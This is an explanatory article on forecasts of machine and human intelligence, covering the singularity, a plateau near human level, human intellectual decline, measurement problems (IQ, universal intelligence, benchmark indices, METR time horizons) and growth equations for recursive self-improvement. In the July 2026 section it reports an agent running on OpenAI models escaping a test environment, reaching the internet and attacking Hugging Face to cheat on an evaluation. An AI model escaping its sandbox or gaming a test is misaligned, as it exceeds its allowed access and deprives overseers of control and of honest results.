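# Human and machine intelligence: runaway AI growth, an AI plateau near human level, and human intellectual decline

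## The three scenarios and where they come from

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines that do mental work, such as translating a text, diagnosing an illness or writing a computer program. Mathematicians were already asking in the early 1950s whether such machines would one day surpass humans. Three scenarios cover much of the range of answers. In the *singularity*, AI improves at an accelerating rate and soon far exceeds human intelligence. In a *limited singularity*, AI improves quickly and then levels off near the human level. In *human intellectual decline*, people hand so much of their thinking to machines that their own mental abilities decline and remain lower.

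### The picture the scenarios share

All three scenarios can be drawn on a graph of intelligence over time, with one line for humans and one for machines. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) describe a typical version in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* The machine line starts below the human line, reaches it, then passes it at a moment they call takeoff and rises further and further above it.

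In the singularity scenario, the line for human intelligence is flat, so people in 2050 are roughly as intelligent as people were in 2000. The machine line gets steeper as it rises, crosses the human line once and stays above it. The limited singularity has the same flat human line and the same steep early climb, but the machine line then levels off slightly below, at or slightly above the human line. During that climb, an observer could not tell from the curve alone which of these two scenarios was under way. In the decline scenario, the human line slopes down, and the machine line can have almost any shape. It may be rising steeply, or it may have stopped rising years ago, and a human line that kept falling would still eventually meet it.

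*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) collects the usual definitions of the levels on the vertical axis. Narrow AI handles a fixed set of tasks in one domain, sometimes far better than any person, but even the best chess program cannot navigate a city. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) handles a wide range of tasks, and Google DeepMind describes it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. By that description, AGI is human-level AI, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom also marks two human levels on the scale, one for a single person and a much higher one for all of humanity combined. A machine could outperform any individual and still fall far short of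 humanity as a whole, so "near human level" covers a wide range of ability.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. One that doubles every year is 32 times its starting size after five years and 1,024 times after ten. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a multiplication, exponential growth appears as a straight line, with no point at which it suddenly takes off. It also has a finite value at every date. Only growth faster than exponential can produce a mathematical singularity, a point in time at which an equation gives an infinite value, and that is a property of the equation rather than a forecast. A plateau is a period when growth has almost stopped because the quantity is close to a ceiling. The S-shaped curve that ends in a plateau looks exponential at first.

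### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, next lists a 1959 text by Turing's colleague, the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed how this could happen.

Six years later, Good (1965) published the statement that later writers quote. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence "far behind". Good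 added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of the networks behind present-day AI, but he wrongly thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built within the twentieth century. His core argument does not establish how quickly machines would improve. Its premises hold equally well for a machine that needs a decade to design a successor one per cent better, which nobody would call an explosion, so rapid improvement requires a further assumption.

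Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave runaway AI growth the name "singularity". His list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, identifies a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as the first attempt to present the idea in print. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, set it out in full. The essay predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

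Vinge expected acceleration by analogy with evolution. Natural selection can test a new solution only in the world, while people can run "what if" exercises in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such exercises even faster would be to people what people are to animals. They would also work on building still more intelligent minds, so each round would take less time than the one before. Vinge called this a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded". The mathematician John von Neumann had used the same word in a conversation that his colleague Stan Ulam later recorded, but Vinge thought von Neumann was referring to ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

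Vinge's essay describes four routes to superhuman intelligence, and only one is a computer that becomes intelligent on its own. The others are large networks together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The essay also describes a world in which none of this happens. In that world, engineers fail to automate their increasingly complex design work, hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s, and people enjoy "a golden age" that is also an end of progress.

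Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, proposed the dates that came into common use. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* quotes his prediction that in 2029 an AI will pass a valid Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and so reach human level. He puts the singularity in 2045. On the radio programme Science Friday, Kurzweil explained the earlier date. He had charted how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money buys, and found a 75-quadrillionfold rise over 81 years, or a doubling about every seventeen months. He judged that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second, and used the chart to estimate when the fixed sum would buy that many.

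The later date is also a threshold on the same kind of line. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the 2005 book that made the forecast famous, Kurzweil expected the computing capacity produced each year in the mid-2040s to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He considered that change profound enough to call the singularity, unlike the changes he expected in the early 2030s. An exponential curve doesn't change abruptly at 2045, and the singularity would have come ten doublings sooner if Kurzweil had chosen a threshold of a million times instead.

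In all of this, human intelligence stays the same or rises. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, worried that it would fall. A machine can match people because it has risen to their level or because they have sunk to its level, and Scaruffi called the meeting point in either case the "Turing Point". People would decline through lack of practice. A person who always follows the phone's navigator never learns to find the way without it, and Scaruffi expected the same of every skill that a machine takes over. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, likewise blames automation for "dumbing down humans" through the loss of critical thinking. Scaruffi argued from everyday examples rather than measurements, and the argument about human decline does not depend on Scaruffi's other claim, which has held up poorly, that machines were getting faster but not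 much smarter.

### What "singularity" has meant

On the graph, Kurzweil's human line also turns upward and joins the machine line. He told WNYC Studios that people will become "a hybrid of biological and non-biological intelligence" and that the growing predominance of the non-biological part is "basically what we mean by the singularity". According to its publisher, Penguin, the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, predicts that by 2045 people will be able to connect their brains directly with AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold.

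*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, concluded that the word "singularity" was being used for two very different scenarios. Either artificial minds surpass people and perhaps threaten their existence, or people merge with technology and become superintelligent themselves. On Eden's reading, the careful accounts share accelerating change, superintelligence and a discontinuity in human history. Eden traced the metaphor to black holes, where nobody outside can see past the event horizon, rather than to mathematical infinities.

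The confusion continued after Eden's report. Communications of the ACM describes Kurzweil's 2005 book as a forecast that machines will replace humanity, and its sequel as softening that forecast to a merger. Eden had already classified the 2005 book as a merger forecast eight years before the sequel appeared. An admiring newsletter, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (2026), combines Kurzweil's date with Good's process. It gives 2045 as the year when AI surpasses all human intelligence combined and begins recursive self-improvement, the repeated use of AI to build more capable AI.

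"Limited singularity" is a descriptive label with no comparable history and no standard definition. By Eden's criteria or Vinge's it is something of a misnomer, since a machine that levels off near human level is not superintelligent. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020), a paper on AI and legal reasoning, notes that some people use "singularity" more loosely, for the mere arrival of human-level AI, and that others believe nothing feasible lies beyond human intellect, so that reaching it is "the capstone limit". *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) raises the milder doubt that there may not be enough room above human level for exponential improvement to go further than "a small number of degrees". Vinge's golden age is also a plateau, though a lower one, because in it the machines never become intelligent. Policy planners also describe futures without a runaway,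 under other names. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sets out five scenarios that range from a new "AI winter", a collapse of interest and investment, to an intelligence explosion.

### The dispute of July 2026

On the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the remark and noted that, the week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, also announced that the singularity had begun.

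In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman argued that the singularity would arrive gradually, as one improvement after another became routine. According to Fortune (2025), "takeoff" in AI circles refers to the moment when AI begins to improve itself, though Altman did not yet mean fully automated self-improvement. A claim of gradual change is hard to refute because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observed, each new capability could be taken as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

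Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied to Altman within the week in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They use a definition of the singularity that they credit to Vinge, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself, and they deny that present systems do either. A language model's internal settings stay fixed once its training ends, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. AI does generate training data and write code that improves the software around a model, but only within processes that people start. Riemer and Peter grant that AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract or writing code, but they say it is hopeless at other things any child can do, and that there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb.

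The point about fixed settings is weaker than it looks, because Good's argument requires machines to design their successors, not to rewrite themselves while they run. The human role in the process is the better objection to Altman, though that role can shrink from year to year. Brian Jackson, of the firm Info-Tech Research Group, also objected, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

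### Three questions in one graph

These people were partly arguing past one another, which is easy to do because the graph combines questions that have separate answers. One is whether the two lines can share an axis. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that an exponential curve of intelligence presupposes that all minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. Without that ranking, whatever is growing exponentially isn't intelligence. For example, Vinge's "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs much faster, sits on the human line if the axis measures quality of thought, but far above it if the axis measures work done in a day.

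Two people who agree on how to measure intelligence, even crudely, could still disagree about whether machine intelligence will grow faster or level off. They would also need separate evidence about human intelligence, because a record of what AI can do doesn't show whether people reason better or worse than they used to.

The effect on people of a gap between human and machine intelligence depends on its cause as well as its size. If machines improved, people can still do everything they could do before, but if people declined, they can't, even where machines are no better than they were. The size of the gap also doesn't determine who is in control, which is why Good made his promise of a last invention conditional on the machine being docile.

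## Whether human and machine intelligence fit on one scale

A graph with one line for humans and one for machines needs a unit on its vertical axis. Many writers choose IQ, the only measure of intelligence most people know. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane use it to describe how intelligent machines might become: "At an IQ of 200, we remain competitors. At 1000, we become invisible." They equate an IQ of 1000 with a million times the human capacity to solve problems. Neither that score nor the conversion has a defined meaning, because an IQ is a rank within a human population.

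### What an IQ score is

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces the IQ score back to Alfred Binet, who built the first modern intelligence test in 1905 from thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits. Binet compared each child with others of the same age. A later formula divided a child's "mental age" by the real one and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Psychologists have since dropped mental age and now rank people by their results, assigning scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and usually a standard deviation of 15. A person with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98 per cent of the population.

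IQ ranks people against each other, so it has a maximum. The top scorer among the eight billion people alive would have an IQ of about 195. A score of 200 describes roughly one person in 76 billion, and a score of 1000 describes one person in a number with almost 800 digits. If an AI answers every question on an IQ test correctly, the testers learn only that the test was too easy.

The conversion to "a million times" fails for a different reason. Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that the average of 100 is only a convention. If testers set the average at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, the reasoning that makes an IQ of 150 "50 per cent smarter" than average would make a person who scored 3 infinitely smarter. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane concede that IQ misses some forms of intelligence, but a broader test would have the same problem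 if it still reported ranks.

IQ is also a poor scale for plotting human intelligence over time, because testers reset the average to 100 each time they renew a test's norms, which keeps the line flat. Researchers can detect a rise or fall only by scoring new people against old norms.

### Universal intelligence and the AGI score

Legg and Hutter concluded that machines need an absolute measure. They defined intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. A good player guesses one head each time, unless the results suggest that the coins are biased. The formula adds up an agent's success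 over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a program can describe. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 20 more bits than another counts for about a millionth as much.

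This scale ranks simple machines sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, gets a very low score because it fails at everything else. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, is at the top. No real computer could run it. Since nothing can score higher than AIXI, even a machine that improved forever would eventually level off on this scale.

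Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Legg and Veness worked on an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but acknowledged that turning the definition into a practical test was not straightforward. The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects that justification. Different weights could reverse the order of any two agents if each does better than the other in some environments. More basically, a graph with a human line needs a human score, and Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. They suspected that the brain, which is specialised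 for the human senses, might not do especially well.

A second approach measures AI against human cognitive abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI on ten equally weighted broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from a century of human test results. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

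*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues highly for using tested methods and specifying precisely which human it uses for comparison, but finds it unclear on whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. The total score is less reliable than the ten separate scores. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they describe equal weights as one choice among many. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares several ways of averaging the scores, because a severe weakness in one faculty usually impairs a person as a whole. One of these is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. A single zero reduces that total to zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 come out equal.

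The AGI score also stops at 100 per cent, so it can measure machines' progress towards human level but not how far they surpass it. A mathematics teacher and a machine that settled a famous conjecture every week could both get full marks for mathematics.

### Benchmark indices and time horizons

The two measures that appear most often in graphs of AI progress have no such ceiling. Developers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but a benchmark becomes useless once models answer nearly everything on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that a model's score depends on its capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α:

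score = σ(α(C − D))

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent, a model two units higher scores 88 per cent, and a model one unit lower scores 27 per cent. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. Models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests.

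The data do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. GPT-5 scores 2.65 in the original paper but 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version published by the research group Epoch AI, which describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves". The index has no human score because only models were tested. It also reduces all ability to one number, which Ho and colleagues admit is a simplification. For instance, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involved images.

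The time horizon is based partly on human performance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. If a model succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks that take people 15 minutes, half of those that take an hour, and 20 per cent of those that take four hours, its time horizon is one hour. The number measures how hard the tasks are, and the AI may finish them much faster than a person would.

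A model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR (2026) reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that a model which could handle hours of programming had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, and the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. Of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. METR (2026) also found that correcting one statistical modelling mistake cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. These problems cast little doubt on the rise in horizons, which is far larger than the corrections, but they make small changes in its rate hard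 to interpret.

### One record, three curves

Even a perfect measurement would not settle the shape of the curve. The table shows three descriptions of an invented record in which an AI's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every year. The last column uses the logistic formula with a slope of 1.

| Year | Time horizon (hours) | Doublings since the start | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
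| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 94% |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 97% |

The second column is exponential, the third is linear, and the fourth is flattening into a plateau, but all three describe the same AI. Whether progress is exponential or reaches a plateau depends on the measure chosen, so anyone who calls AI progress exponential has to say which quantity is growing exponentially.

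Changing the axis can even create a mathematical singularity. If a model's exam score rises steadily from 50 to 100 per cent over five years, its odds of answering a question correctly rise from 1 to 1.5, 2.3, 4 and 9, then become infinite in the fifth year. In a similar example, Lewis says the best chess programs would never lose to a human, however many games they played, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

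The same thing happens with real data. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year. They also found that a model's time horizon is approximately exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is its capability, so each yearly gain of 0.55 multiplies the horizon by 7.6. Progress looks steady on the capability index and explosive when measured by time horizon, but Lewis calls the two "essentially the same picture" with a different vertical axis.

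Lewis thinks the exponential growth in METR's time horizons may come from the human completion times used to measure them rather than from the machines. Human completion times grow very quickly as tasks get harder. A problem that takes a doctoral student in mathematics an afternoon might take an ordinary graduate weeks. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the human time, steady progress by an AI will appear as an exponential in hours. Taking hours literally also leads to odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes, so a single update would count as more progress than the whole previous history of AI. The best argument for using hours is that employers pay for them, and an AI that can do tasks twice as long may be twice as useful. But that is a claim about economic value, and Lewis finds the link between time horizons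 and measured productivity loose.

Rescaling intelligence scores in any way that keeps higher scores above lower ones does not change which of two systems is ahead, whether a line is rising, flat or falling, or the date on which one line crosses another. It also does not change the number of years between two landmarks, since the horizontal axis is ordinary time. But it can change whether one mind counts as ten times smarter than another, whether progress is accelerating, and whether the gap between two lines has doubled.

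Both the Epoch index and METR's time horizon show faster progress from 2024, but Lewis suggests that they may share a fault, so they may not be independent evidence of acceleration. Many new benchmarks from that period tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which were the new models' strengths, and they separated strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests had. This could make steady progress look like acceleration. Lewis considers the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would fit the same data.

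Lewis's scepticism also has limits, because people can often rank differences by size without a unit of measurement. Few would doubt, for example, that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between the United States and Iceland. Lewis accepts that such judgements rule out the most absurd scales for AI, but doubts that they can settle finer questions. The singularity and the limited singularity are clearest when defined by landmarks. A forecast that machines will pass the best human expert in every science and then, within three years, all the world's research institutions together means the same thing on every scale. So does a forecast that they will pass the expert but still trail the institutions thirty years later.

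### The case against a single axis

All of this assumes that minds can be ranked by intelligence. The technology writer Kevin Kelly denies this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), a post on the blog The Technium. He compares the scale of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which placed fish below reptiles and reptiles below mammals. Every living species has an equally long line of ancestors, so a disc with all living species on its rim is a more accurate diagram. Likewise, nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and predicts that no single machine will do everything better than people do.

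Kelly's examples show that measuring intelligence with a single number loses information, but some minds can still be ranked without such a number. A machine that was better than a person at every mental task would rank higher however the tasks were weighted. Kelly's argument therefore depends on an engineering forecast that no such machine will exist.

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and Lewis notes that AI models show the same pattern across benchmarks. One axis is therefore useful for comparing humans, and another for comparing models. But the two axes point in different directions, and an IQ test would be a poor way to rank models. Lewis imagines a bat scientist who reports that humans have astonishing vision and atrocious sonar. As a compromise, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the ten abilities in the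 AGI score to two dimensions, and leaves vision and hearing out of both.

Another reply to Kelly is that the danger and usefulness of an AI depend on which tasks it can do, whatever its overall intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI. One could engineer a pandemic, another could attack power grids and financial systems, and a third could do all the research needed to build a better AI. The third is enough to start the process Good described, even if it can't do everyday tasks such as making coffee. Kelly's squirrel example doesn't count against this, because remembering acorns doesn't give a squirrel power over anyone.

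This reply preserves the most important part of the singularity scenario but narrows it. A machine that excels at AI research may not excel at diplomacy, so a forecast has to argue for each ability separately. Power also requires factories, money and other people's cooperation, which supports Kelly's point that intelligence is only one factor in progress. Kelly also suggests that intelligence may have a limit not far above the human level, reasoning that no physical quantity is infinite. But a finite limit could still be far above the human level.

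### Which human to compare

The human line on the scale has to represent particular people, and existing measures use different ones. The AGI score uses a well-educated adult, and Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude the combined knowledge of all such adults. METR uses professionals with about five years of experience on average, most of them from leading universities, but gives them tasks they have not seen before, so they resemble new employees more than established ones. On tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times faster than outside professionals. An AI with a ten-hour horizon on such tasks when measured against the outsiders would have a one-hour horizon when measured against METR's engineers.

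An average person, or even an average expert, is not a usable baseline for the hardest problems. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. No amount of time may have been enough. A machine could be far better than most physicists at ordinary work and still be unable to do what Einstein did.

Humanity as a whole is a still higher standard, and no test measures it. Its abilities depend on universities, laboratories, libraries and computers, and those computers now run AI, so each improvement in AI also raises this standard. People with AI will outperform AI alone as long as they contribute something and know when to let the AI work alone. By this standard, machines overtake humanity only when human help no longer improves the result.

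Testing the decline scenario requires the opposite baseline, a person working without AI. Someone who writes better reports with AI each year may be writing worse ones without it, and a single line for human ability can't show both trends. A time horizon could hide the decline entirely. If programmers lost practice and took twice as long on every task, and METR timed a new group of them, it would find that the horizon of an unchanged AI had doubled.

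## How self-improvement could produce runaway growth

Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, but he left open how long each round of improvement would take and how much it would add. Mathematical models make explicit assumptions about both. They represent AI capability as a single number, A, although capability is hard to measure, and specify how the speed at which A rises depends on its current level. Depending on that relation, A can grow more and more slowly, grow by a constant percentage each year, or reach infinity on a definite date.

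### The growth equation

Economists usually make the speed of progress depend on a power of A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from their equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

dA/dt is the rate at which capability rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r is the returns exponent, which determines how strongly the rate depends on the capability already reached. If r is 0, better AI does nothing to speed up progress, and A rises in a straight line. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate. Doubling A raises the rate by only 41 per cent if r is 0.5, but by 183 per cent if r is 1.5.

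The table shows how far the resulting curves diverge within two years. Each starts at A = 1, with k = 1 per year.

| Time (years) | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The columns use the formulas (1 + t/2)², e^t and (2/(2 − t))². Growth is slower than exponential when r is below 1 and exponential when r is 1. When r is above 1, growth reaches infinity in a finite time.

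A curve can reach infinity by a fixed date because its doublings get shorter. With r = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 years. With r = 0.5, the first takes 0.83 years and each later one takes 41 per cent longer than the one before. With r = 1.5, the first takes 0.59 years and each later one takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. The times 0.59, 0.41, 0.29, 0.21 and so on add up to two years in total, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period.

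With the same starting values, A becomes infinite after 1/(r − 1) years, which is ten years if r is 1.1 and a hundred if r is 1.01. This follows from a solution that the roboticist Moravec (2003) worked out for exponents slightly above 1 in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. The singularity comes later as r approaches 1, but disappears only when r reaches 1. An observer would struggle to predict a singularity that far away. After ten years, A has grown about 38,000-fold if r is 1.01 and about 22,000-fold if r is 1, a difference that any rough measure of AI capability could easily fail to detect.

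### Where the exponent comes from

Ord derives r from the economics of research. The economist Charles Jones proposed a model in 1995 in which technology, A, improves at a rate that depends on the number of researchers, L, and on the level technology has already reached:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ (lambda) captures duplicated effort. If it is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them pursue the same idea or get in each other's way. β (beta) captures the tendency of ideas to get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Whenever β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces growth that is slower than exponential. Jones explained the exponential growth of technology by the growth of the population, which technology had itself made possible.

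AI that can do research as well as people would make the workforce much easier to expand. Its size would depend on how much computing power was available for research, C, and on how efficiently the AI used that power. If A now stands for this efficiency, then L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

As long as C changes slowly, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, meaning the growing workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty of the research. For example, a λ of 0.8 and a β of 0.5 make r equal to 1.3. If β is 1 instead, r falls to 0.8, and the machines' contribution doesn't offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

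*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in words. AI enlarges the effective workforce for AI research, and that workforce builds better AI, which enlarges the workforce further. The paper focuses on software because a company can use an improved system for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

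Chan and colleagues also use the letter r, but for the ratio λ/β. The threshold is 1 for both versions of r, because each exceeds 1 only when λ is larger than β, but their values usually differ. With a λ of 0.8 and a β of 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 while the exponent in the growth equation is 1.3. Anyone using an estimate of the ratio in the growth equation, such as the range of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite, therefore needs to convert it first.

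Ord also points out that A measures efficiency in this derivation, so the model describes a "labour explosion", in which the same computers run more and more researchers of the original quality, rather than growing intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and presumably would when that brought greater gains.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) expected a given amount of computing power to achieve least when used for more minds, more when used for larger or faster minds, and most when used for better-designed ones. A hundred people working for one year cannot replace ten people working for ten years, and no number of chimpanzees can match one human's intellectual output. Yudkowsky offered the ranking as an informal judgement and acknowledged that there was little solid data on how human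 intelligence changes with brain size. But if the ranking is even roughly right, a model that counts only workers leaves out the main factor in Good's argument.

### Researchers who run on computers

Long before the recent economic models, Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, wrote equations for a research workforce that speeds up its own growth in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Computing power per dollar was then doubling about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that this pace depended on the size of the computer science community, so once machines had doubled the community, the next doubling of computing power per dollar would take two years.

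In his model, c is the size of the community, human and artificial together, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, R is annual spending on AI researchers, and a is a constant:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

More money and cheaper computing enlarge the community, and a larger community lowers the price of computing faster. Together, the equations make the community grow at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, which corresponds to r = 2. Solomonoff counted time from the point when artificial researchers were about to match the human community. If annual spending was enough to buy a second community of the same size at the starting price, the singularity, where c becomes infinite, came after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.5 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

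Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) presents a similar model, in which each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long-running trend of regular doublings in computing hardware. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a singularity.

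Moravec thought the assumption about knowledge was "surely too optimistic", because a new discovery often makes an old one obsolete instead of adding to its effect. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. If total computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, growth again leads to a singularity. He justified using the square by assuming that knowledge increases both the power of each computer and the number of computers.

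Yudkowsky reached the same pattern while questioning Kurzweil. One of Kurzweil's charts showed computing power rising along its historical trend even after a thousand-dollar computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why minds of that power would not speed up the trend, and Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of them. Yudkowsky objected that the trend depends on how fast the engineers work. If human engineers double computing speed in 18 months, engineers who run on the computers they design would need 18 months for the first doubling, nine for the next and four and a half for the one after. These times add up to 36 months, when computing speed would become infinite. Yudkowsky did not trust these numbers as a forecast, but he concluded that faster researchers should produce faster progress.

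Robin Hanson, an economist who debated the subject with Yudkowsky, distrusted this style of reasoning because it relies on quantities nobody has measured, such as the underlying difficulty of designing chips. He preferred to compare AI with earlier transitions, including the arrival of farming and of industry, after which the economy settled into faster exponential growth. Yudkowsky replied with the economist Robert Lucas's principle that statistical patterns can break down when the behaviour that produced them changes. The trade-off between inflation and unemployment broke down in this way in the 1970s. The principle is a good reason not to extend a trend that human researchers produced to a time when machines do the research, but it can't be used to estimate how far the new trend would depart from the old one.

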